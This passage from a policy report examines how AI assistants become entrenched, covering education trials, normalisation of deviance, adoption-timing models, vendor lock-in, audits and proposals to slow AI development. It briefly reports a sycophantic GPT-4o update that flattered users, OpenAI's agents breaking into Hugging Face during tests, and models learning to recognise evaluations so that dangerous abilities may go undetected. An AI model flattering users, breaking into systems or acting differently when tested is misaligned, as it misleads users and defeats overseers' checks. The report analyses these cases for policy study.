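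Being someone's first assistant may also help a product keep them. In the survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 71.9% of ChatGPT's users said it was the first AI model they had used. Their average satisfaction rating was 4.16, compared with 2.82 among users who had come from another product. Familiarity could explain the gap, but people who had already tried something else may be harder to please, and many dissatisfied early users had probably left before the survey. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that rivals may be running out of time to displace ChatGPT as habits form. Anthropic's rise among businesses suggests that a familiar first product can still lose its lead, at least among organisations.

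### Education: large agreements before settled evidence

Some of the largest agreements in education came more than a year before the main trials of AI tutors. In February 2025, OpenAI and California State University announced that ChatGPT would be available to more than 460,000 students on 23 campuses. Estonia announced a national programme the same month and began it in September with about 20,000 secondary-school students. In November, OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free to American schoolteachers until June 2027.

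Seven months before the California agreement, schools already had some reason for caution, because there was evidence that the way a chatbot gave help could affect whether students learned. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students in Turkey an AI model to practise mathematics with. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than their classmates during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Other students used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

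Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in real courses: Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, *One Click Away* by Oreopoulos and Low, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by Liu and colleagues.

| Published | Where | What students received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Schools in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
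| August 2026 | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from the lessons without a tutor |
| October 2026 | Courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Access to an AI tutor within the course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to above 60% of it, and a loss of 0.37 would leave the same student above only about 36%. Both effects are large for education. The gain in Sierra Leone exceeded a year of typical progress, but the strongest students benefited most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest. Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's product.

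The three results do not necessarily conflict. Teachers in Sierra Leone organised the sessions, while students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. The small gains in Tennessee are therefore weak evidence of what regular use would do, and the hospital trial has the same limitation. The university result is the most worrying for institutions that only provide access, but one trial at one university cannot establish how often grades would fall elsewhere. None of the three trials tested a general assistant available for every subject, which is what California State University bought.

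The university trial appeared 20 months after the California agreement. A student who began a two-year master's degree when the agreement was announced would have almost finished by then. A large university could have learned something sooner by giving a randomly chosen half of its campuses access a term before the others and comparing the results.

Many students were already using ChatGPT on their own accounts, so administrators were not simply deciding whether students would have AI. A university agreement can give poorer students access to the same tools as richer ones and set better terms for privacy, but it can also make the university depend on the company. Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that cloud credits and industrial partnerships give researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but may steer them towards topics that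 suit a provider's platform. This matters because schools and universities rely on academic researchers to find out whether the products work.

### Whether this is "normalisation of deviance"

Some critics describe the casual adoption of AI as *normalisation of deviance*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and engineers had not expected hot gas to damage them. They found damage after a flight in 1981 and again after later ones.

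Vaughan traces a repeated sequence in which engineers formally recognised a sign of danger, reviewed the evidence and decided that the risk was acceptable, and NASA launched again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and the next review started from the new standard. Vaughan argues that most of the people involved followed the rules. They departed from the original standard in small steps, and few of them saw any step as a departure.

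The reasoning was weak because a short run of successes proves little about rare failures. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried an 11% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 6% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The concept fully applies to AI only when an organisation has a standard, sees repeated evidence that its practice falls short, and habitually accepts the shortfall because nothing terrible has happened yet. Most adoption in education does not meet the first condition. No general rule required schools to wait for a randomised trial before buying software, so a university that signed early acted on thin evidence but did not depart from its own standard. That may be just as harmful, but it needs a different explanation.

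OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o comes closer to Vaughan's pattern. The company's rules discouraged sycophancy, some staff noticed that a new version seemed wrong, and managers released it after reviewing the numbers. OpenAI then accepted a milder form of the known fault by restoring an earlier version that was also sycophantic. But the company reversed the worst update within days and added a new test, whereas Vaughan describes a standard that weakened steadily over years. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause does not fit well either, because the company changed its standard openly and gave reasons.

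The idea of normalised deviance fits best inside organisations that use AI every day. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger warns that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof that a system is secure. Something similar could happen in an insurance office that requires staff to check every AI-written summary. If the first 200 contain no serious errors, staff may start to skim, even though that record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. An office that produces 1,000 summaries a month could then be sending out 15 bad ones unnoticed. It would take observation of offices, rather than the example of the shuttle disaster, to establish whether this is common.

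### Early access as a benefit that people choose

Many people began using AI without being steered to it by a default. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing records from home computers to track visits to ChatGPT's website, which people had to seek out. Use grew rapidly, and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster than older ones. The records exclude phones, so they probably understate how many people chose AI for themselves. Most people in Zou's survey had also tried a second assistant, so they had not simply accepted the first one they came across.

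Waiting also means forgoing possible benefits. If the result from Sierra Leone holds up elsewhere, a ministry that delays a similar programme by two years denies two cohorts of children a substantial gain. Marciniak, who criticises the power of large technology companies, accepts that experiments have found that AI improves workers' performance and speeds up some tasks. Colville welcomes the prospect of agents saving time for non-experts. A bundled tool may be the only version these people try, and a free year lets someone on a low income find out whether a subscription is worth paying for.

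Some of the ways AI tools become the default are easier to defend as free choice than others. The hospital patients could ignore the chatbot, and mostly did. The defence is weaker for Microsoft's Australian subscribers if, as the ACCC alleges, they did not know they could keep their old plan. Students may have no practical choice when a teacher builds a course around an AI tutor.

Even a well-informed buyer can misjudge a product whose effects appear late. Students in Turkey who solved far more practice problems with a chatbot had good reason to think it was helping. Their exam results showed otherwise, but only because the researchers had taken the chatbot away and had a comparison group of classmates who had never used it. As access becomes universal, such groups become harder to find.

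## Why harm can be hard to correct once use is widespread

Suppose a school learns that the AI tutor it has used for three years has weakened its students' mathematics. It can cancel the contract in an afternoon, but its teachers have rebuilt their lessons around the tutor and its students cannot get the three years back. The school needed either an earlier warning or an easier way to return to its old methods.

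### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes this problem. While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its effects to justify changing it, and by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could easily have altered it, but nobody could foresee air pollution from traffic or lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage but found it much harder to correct.

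Collingridge's main explanation was *entrenchment*, in which other technologies come to depend on an established one, so that changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes further obstacles he identified. Competitors may put all their effort into improving one design and stop looking for alternatives. Technologies with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure also cost a lot to redirect. A chatbot's standing instructions don't have these features, and OpenAI could withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Cutting back would be much harder for an economy that had built many data centres for AI agents, because data centres have all three.

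Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, even if they cost more at the start. Croy objects that nobody can tell how much to spend on this flexibility without some idea of the harm it guards against. A carmaker in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because nobody had foreseen the problem or had the means to measure it.

Croy also thinks that, for most technologies, people know something about the effects before it is too late to act. In 1990, for example, people could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the first cars. AI in education is similar because California State University had some evidence from the Turkish experiment on chatbots before it signed its agreement with OpenAI.

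Governments face a version of the dilemma too, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". They may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive data.

### When it pays to adopt slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, treat the dilemma as a question of timing. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm appears at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. They give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using tools like ChatGPT even after it is clear that the tools harm learning.

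In this model, a planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector switch when

- the extra output this year is greater than
- the chance that harm appears this year × the chance that the sector is then stuck × the long-run loss from being stuck.

Each year without harm makes the planner more confident, so more sectors should switch over time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm takes an average of 20 years to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula gives the shares in this table.

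| Years passed | Chance that the technology is harmful, if no harm has appeared | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the first few decades, because the damage grows with its abilities. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them.

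These delays are long partly because the two technologies are equally productive in the first year, so switching at once gains nothing. If the slower-improving technology began with a 20% advantage, the first sectors could switch after about 3 years instead of 18, and the last after about 35 years instead of 43. A tool that already saves its users a lot of time therefore justifies an earlier start, but the riskiest uses should still wait for decades.

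Companies would adopt the technology sooner than the planner because others bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a company's own loss is the square root of the damage to society. A company in the most dangerous sector then counts damage of about 2.2 times its output instead of 5 times. The last sector switches after about 31 years instead of 43 if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and after about 40 years instead of 59 if it improves by 3.8%. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then have little reason to wait.

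### When people learn by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread, but they accept that society might learn more from early use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harm only if people use the technology.

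The following example uses Gans's set-up with invented figures. If everyone uses AI for a year, society gains $1 billion. If AI is harmful, it also does $3 billion of damage, for a net loss of $2 billion. When only some people use it, the benefits and damage shrink in proportion. The chance of discovering harm during the first year equals the share of people using AI, so it is 40% if 40% use it. Everyone can then decide again for a second and final year. The table shows how many people should adopt in the first year, with society's expected gain over both years in brackets.

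| What happens after adoption | 30% chance that AI is harmful | 35% chance that AI is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| People learn nothing from use | Everyone ($0.20 billion) | Nobody ($0) |
| People may discover harm, and can stop | Everyone ($0.80 billion) | Everyone ($0.60 billion) |
| People may discover harm, but cannot stop | 58% ($0.30 billion) | 46% ($0.10 billion) |

At a 35% chance of harm, AI loses $50 million on average in its first year, so it isn't worth using if people will learn nothing from it. If they can stop, the first year works as an experiment, and the 65% chance that AI proves safe and brings in $1 billion the next year is well worth the initial loss. If they cannot stop, those who adopted AI keep suffering damage when it proves harmful, so it is better to try it on a smaller scale. The chance to learn therefore gives a moderately pessimistic planner a reason to start, but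 it makes an optimistic planner more cautious about irreversible adoption, because there is now a reason to wait for the result.

Gans's conclusion also depends on how quickly use reveals harm. He assumes that doubling the number of users doubles the chance of finding it. With a 35% chance of harm and irreversible adoption, the best plan under this assumption is worth about $100 million. If a trial with 10% of the population were instead certain to expose any harm, that trial would be worth $575 million. So even if evidence can come only from use, a limited trial can be better than having everyone use the product at once.

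Some effects appear only when many people use a product or after a long time. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once it is widely deployed. In schools, AI could make assessment harder and discourage students at first, but offer them better individual teaching later. A short trial might therefore lead a school to reject something useful. He thinks laboratory evidence carries over better for products such as medicines than for AI, because medicines behave in much the same way outside the laboratory.

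### The developers' case for gradual release

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment assumes, as Gans does, that a developer can't find all of a system's faults until people use it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports this assumption, because users quickly noticed the flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which is another reason to doubt laboratory evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as a result. But this also makes each release riskier, because the public may be the first to encounter those abilities.

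Learning from release also requires somebody to look for harm. When OpenAI released the update, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so millions of people could use the product without the company learning much about that risk. Gans's model shows that a lack of bad news is weak evidence of safety when use is unlikely to expose harm. Suppose there is a 35% chance that a product is harmful. A year without bad news lowers that estimate to 21% if a year of use had a 50% chance of exposing the harm, but only to 33% if it had a 10% chance.

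Iterative deployment is gradual in the sense that it limits how much more capable each model is than the last, but it does not limit how many people use each model. A developer could still learn from use by releasing a new feature to a small share of its customers and measuring the effects before offering it to the rest, but it would risk losing some of the customers still waiting to a rival.

The planner in Gans's model also counts all the damage and stops when harm comes to light. A developer bears only part of the damage and decides for itself whether the evidence is serious enough to act on. When OpenAI withdrew the April update to GPT-4o, for example, it settled for a less sycophantic version. The case for learning through release is therefore strongest for faults that users notice quickly and the developer has its own reasons to fix, and much weaker for delayed effects such as the exam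 results in Turkey.

### How lock-in weakens the pressure to fix faults

Gans deliberately leaves the cause of irreversibility out of his model. Burnat and Davidson examine one reason why harm may continue after adoption, which is that a customer who cannot easily leave has less influence over the seller. Their model has three stages:

1. The seller decides how open its AI system will be to inspection, *t*, and how much to reduce the chance of harm, *e*. Both cost money.
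2. The deployer buys the system if *t* meets a minimum requirement, then decides how closely to monitor it, *m*.
3. Harm may occur. A regulator can penalise the seller only if there is usable evidence, which is more likely when *t* and *m* are higher.

The deployer benefits from monitoring because evidence helps it recover part of its loss, for example through compensation or a credible threat to leave. It can recover a fraction *d* of the loss if switching is free, but only *d*/(1 + *s*) if there is a switching cost *s*. With a switching cost, the deployer therefore monitors less. The seller is then less likely to face a penalty, so it spends less on preventing harm.

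The seller still meets the visible requirement, whatever the switching cost. It supplies only the required documentation because, once its system is open enough for deployers to buy, more openness would cost the seller money and expose it to more penalties. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance* when the seller also does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% without any mitigation, the minimum for *t* is 0.2, and most other quantities, including *d*, equal 1. The two sides' choices then satisfy these equations, in which *Δ* is the additional pressure from independent audits:

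- monitoring: *m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *s*)
- mitigation: *e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + *Δ*, up to a maximum of 0.6

At *s* = 9, the deployer can recover only a tenth of its loss, so it monitors very little (*m* = 0.03). The chance that usable evidence emerges is about 21%. The seller lowers the chance of harm by 0.23, to 0.37. At *s* = 1, the deployer can recover half of its loss and monitors about three times as much. The chance of evidence rises to 26%, and the chance of harm falls to 0.27. The table gives other cases from the same equations.

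| Switching cost (*s*) | Independent audit (*Δ*) | Monitoring (*m*) | Mitigation (*e*) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Extremely high | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Lock-in worsens a problem that would exist without it. Even if switching is free, the chance of harm is 0.21, because the regulator still misses much of the evidence and the seller does not expect to pay for all the harm it causes. Raising the switching cost from 0 to 9 increases the chance of harm by 0.16.

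Independent audits, by contrast, expose the seller to penalties without relying on the deployer. An audit pressure of about 0.42 eliminates harm at any switching cost, as in the last row. Burnat and Davidson's own example of zero harm combines strong audits with a low switching cost, but the low switching cost is not necessary. The result assumes that the auditors are independent and that penalties follow from what they find.

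All these figures are illustrative, and with other values switching costs could matter much more or hardly at all. The switching cost in the equations is not measured in money, so nobody could calculate the chance of harm from a firm's migration bill.

The model also has only one seller, and the deployer buys any system that meets the minimum requirement. In a real market, a bank could reject a compliant but unreliable system and choose a rival's. This is why Tsoy reaches a more hopeful result, in which business customers pay more for a safer AI system because they bear the cost of accidents. Which model fits better depends largely on what buyers can find out before they sign a contract. Trout cites commentators who think businesses struggle to judge an AI system's risks because it is complex, changes quickly and was trained on data they cannot see. If the commentators are right, many buyers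 will discover the faults only after they have come to depend on the system, which is the situation Burnat and Davidson's model fits best.

### What happened after AI systems failed

A direct test of the model would follow deployers after a safety failure and compare those that could leave easily with those that could not. Good evidence of this kind is scarce. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed news reports of AI incidents from three public databases and classified the responses in 6,893 of 9,705 entries. More than three-quarters of the classified entries included at least one type of response missing from an earlier list of safety measures, such as restricting a system, taking legal action or denying the problem. But the study did not check whether announced responses took place or worked, and it used only one article per entry, so it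 would usually miss a customer that left six months later.

Their research does illustrate how evidence can fail to reach the people who need it. A company that denies a fault may protect its reputation, but it also delays information that regulators and courts need to act. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, denial makes usable evidence less likely even when the deployer monitors carefully.

The penalty for an AI product's errors may fall on its users rather than its developer. In the best-known failure among lawyers, *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm for submitting a brief with invented cases from ChatGPT. This gives other law firms a strong reason to check AI-written work, but it puts little direct pressure on OpenAI. A firm could greatly reduce its risk by switching to a specialised legal tool, but it would still have to check every citation. According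 to studies cited by Popchanovska and colleagues, general-purpose models invented material in 58% to 88% of their answers to questions about federal court cases, while specialised tools from two major legal publishers did so in more than 17% of queries.

Business spending gives some evidence that a serious failure does not quickly drive customers away. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet a larger share of the businesses on Ramp paid OpenAI in August than in April. Any customers who left over the breach were too few to reverse the company's growth since the spring. Lock-in could explain why so many stayed, but so could the fact that the breach took place in OpenAI's own tests and did most customers no harm. Large firms may also need more than a month to change supplier.

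Other organisations have dropped AI systems they built themselves. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The tool had learned from a decade of hiring decisions that mostly favoured men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project when it could not reliably correct the bias, though a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Because Amazon owned the tool, it had no outside supplier to threaten or leave, so the case is little evidence for or against Burnat and Davidson's mechanism. But it shows that an organisation can give up a faulty system after years of investment, at least before the system becomes central to its work.

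Withdrawing a system may not undo its effects. Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what remains, such as false entries in a database, procedures that staff designed around the system, and skills they have lost. Nobody has published an investigation into whether Amazon's recruiters kept any habits they had learned from the tool.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to pick out claims that might be fraudulent, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services later removed children from their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, over a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. Reports from that year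 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

The authority was able to stop using the algorithm, so switching costs cannot explain why the families' losses continued. They continued because officials had already acted on the algorithm's results. A portable system or a second supplier would have helped the authority replace the algorithm sooner, but would not have returned any children or erased any debts. For harm of this kind, how long a fault goes undiscovered matters more than how hard it is to change supplier afterwards.

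Customers may oppose a correction, as some users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Burnat and Davidson describe a deployer who always wants less harm and lacks only the power to insist on it. But a user who values the behaviour that makes a product risky doesn't want it corrected, and making it easier to switch could lead that user to a rival that still offers it.

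## Measures against lock-in and against racing, and where they conflict

Most of the law on switching comes from the European Union, which wrote it with search engines, phones and cloud storage in mind. Many of the current proposals to slow AI development come from the developers and their employees. The two efforts have been largely separate, although a rule that makes customers easier to win could also change how fast developers race for them.

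### Helping customers leave

Several tools and rules make it easier to leave an AI product, or to pick a different one at the start.

| Measure | What it transfers or forbids | Whom it covers | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory import tools | Carry over stored facts and sometimes old chats | Anyone joining an assistant that offers one | Claude and Gemini have them |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Gives people a copy of the personal data they supplied | Companies serving people in the EU | Major chatbots let users download transcripts |
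| EU Digital Markets Act | Requires continuous access to data, defaults that users can change, and access to phone functions for rivals | Very large platforms that the European Commission designates | Proceedings on Android and rival AI services opened in January 2026 |
| EU Data Act | Lets customers move data and settings between online services, and bans exit charges from 12 January 2027 | Cloud and online software providers with customers in the EU | Has applied since September 2025 |
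| US judgment against Google | Bans exclusive distribution and limits default contracts to one year | Google | Under appeal |
| EU order on WhatsApp | Restores free access for rival assistants | Meta | Issued in June 2026 |

Anthropic's import tool gives users a prompt that asks their old assistant to list what it has stored, and they paste the answer into Claude. A developer can build such a tool without its rival's help, but the rival's system still has to produce the list.

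The GDPR gives people a legal right to data they have "provided", which regulators take to include records of their activity but not conclusions the company has drawn about them. Someone can therefore demand the chat in which they mentioned their diabetes, but not necessarily the profile the company built from it. Stanford HAI notes that the technical systems needed to make such rights meaningful do not yet exist at scale.

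The Stanford workshop proposed a common format for memory. Each entry would record where it came from, how certain it is and how long it remains valid, and users could grant or withdraw access to each part separately. A student changing maths tutors could share their algebra results without sharing their medical history. But errors would transfer too, so if one tutor wrongly concluded that the student could not handle fractions, the next might start from the same mistake.

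The Digital Markets Act goes further than the GDPR by requiring continuous access to data instead of a single download. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, but the Commission designated none in 2023 or 2024. The Act therefore applied to Gemini mainly through Google's control of Android, and it did not apply to ChatGPT.

The Data Act mainly helps businesses. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. The provider can keep its trade secrets, so a customer could take its prompts and records but probably not the weights of a model it had fine-tuned. The Act bans exit charges, but the customer still has to test whether its software works with the new model, which costs more than the charges.

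Colville argues that easy switching restrains providers of AI agents, because customers can leave one that treats them badly. Measures that make switching easier don't help much if customers never learn of the bad treatment or have never considered another product.

### Limits on defaults

The American judgment against Google covers Gemini as well as search. It limits Google's contracts for default placement to one year, so another developer can bid for the position each year, though only a rich one could outbid Google. Judge Amit Mehta declined to ban payments for placement, partly because phone makers and browser companies depend on them, or to make Google show users a list of search engines to choose from. The judgment does not affect Microsoft's bundling of Copilot.

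The search experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that a choice screen would have changed little, since far more people switched to Bing after trying it than after being asked to choose. If the same is true of AI assistants, free access to rivals inside a popular app may weaken a default more than a choice screen would. The order on WhatsApp provides that kind of access.

### Proposals to slow the race

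In July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

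Axios also describes the main objections. Data centres are an enormous investment, and about 40% of the value of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The letter's call for an international effort is partly a response to that fear, but it does not settle how countries would check on one another.

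Amodei set out more specific proposals in November. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what such waits could achieve. If a much stronger AI model appeared every six months during an 18-month race, three 90-day waits would add about nine months. In Gan's model, the best common rule that adds at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, so waits of this length might reduce the risk considerably. But the developers in Gan's model slow down by moving computing power away from capability research throughout the race, which could have a different effect from stopping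 at set points.

The same model shows why Amodei wants a law instead of a pledge. If all three developers cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 52%. If only one does, it falls to 68%. Even when all three have agreed to slow down, a developer can improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up. Evaluators inside the companies could make this harder to hide, which matters because pacing can fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms can conceal new AI models for a long time.

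### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, much of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It commits each company to four layers of control:

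1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
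4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that the four layers might eventually become law, and promised to carry them out whether or not they do. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

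The third layer, outside audits, is the most useful for correcting faults, because an auditor can find what a locked-in customer has stopped looking for. But in Burnat and Davidson's model, audits work only if they can lead to penalties. Under the accord, the company chooses its own auditor and faces no penalties. The company also doesn't have to publish the results, so customers can't use them to decide whether to leave.

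The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety work by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed. But the developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost. The model doesn't measure how well the accord's monitoring would work, and good audits might catch a dangerous system that extra research would have missed.

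An executive order that Trump signed in June asks companies for early access to their models, and participation is also voluntary. The government's review period fell from 90 days in an earlier version to 30 in the final one, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A fixed review period could ease some of the pressure to release quickly if every developer observed it, but a company losing customers can opt out.

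### What competitors may lawfully agree

If governments do not impose a pace, developers could try to agree on one, but American competition law may forbid it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing, but judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

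Sharing test methods or accident reports is fairly easy to defend under this rule, but a joint pause is much harder to defend because it resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output. Legal uncertainty may discourage even lawful cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

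The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about cyberattacks.

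The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement, a procedure called a business review. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

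Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance of this kind to an exemption. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that regulators may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' professional society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected that defence. A developer that says competition leads to dangerous AI would be making a similar argument.

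In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public calls to "pace the frontier" amounted to an illegal agreement (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). American courts generally require proof of an agreement, so executives who only support the same policy in public may have a good defence.

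As Gan points out, a shared limit on capability research also frees computing power for serving customers. Subscribers would wait longer for better models but might get faster answers or higher usage limits from existing ones. The model does not include prices or customer demand, so it cannot show whether subscribers would be better off overall.

A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. Amodei's proposals therefore depend less on an antitrust exemption than a voluntary pause would.

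### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and freedom from competition law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His doubts carry some weight because he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), who favour safety talks, also criticise the request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call it a ruse but propose a way to structure such talks.

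Part of the charge is right even if every company is sincere. If all developers slow down equally, the leader stays in front and keeps its customers for longer without having to improve its product. This advantage is worth more when those customers are locked in.

The way the government writes the rules can add to large companies' advantage. In August 2026, the White House met large AI companies to settle a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, then kept the framework private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework. A company that cannot read the rules will struggle to prepare for a review that its larger rivals helped design.

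Supporters can reply that a rule need not treat all developers alike. A required wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would mainly delay the developer with the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. Revenue thresholds can spare small companies the cost of compliance, but they would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. Gan suggests treating agreements about research speed and safety separately from agreements about prices or output, but adds that the paper's model does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

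A leading developer that asks for a slowdown to do safety work may be accused of mainly wanting to protect its position. Rules that help customers leave, such as letting them export an assistant's memory and keeping contracts short, would answer that accusation better than assurances would. A developer that wants time for safety work would lose little by agreeing to them, while one that mainly wants to protect its position would lose much of what it hoped to gain.

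### Audits, incident reports and liability

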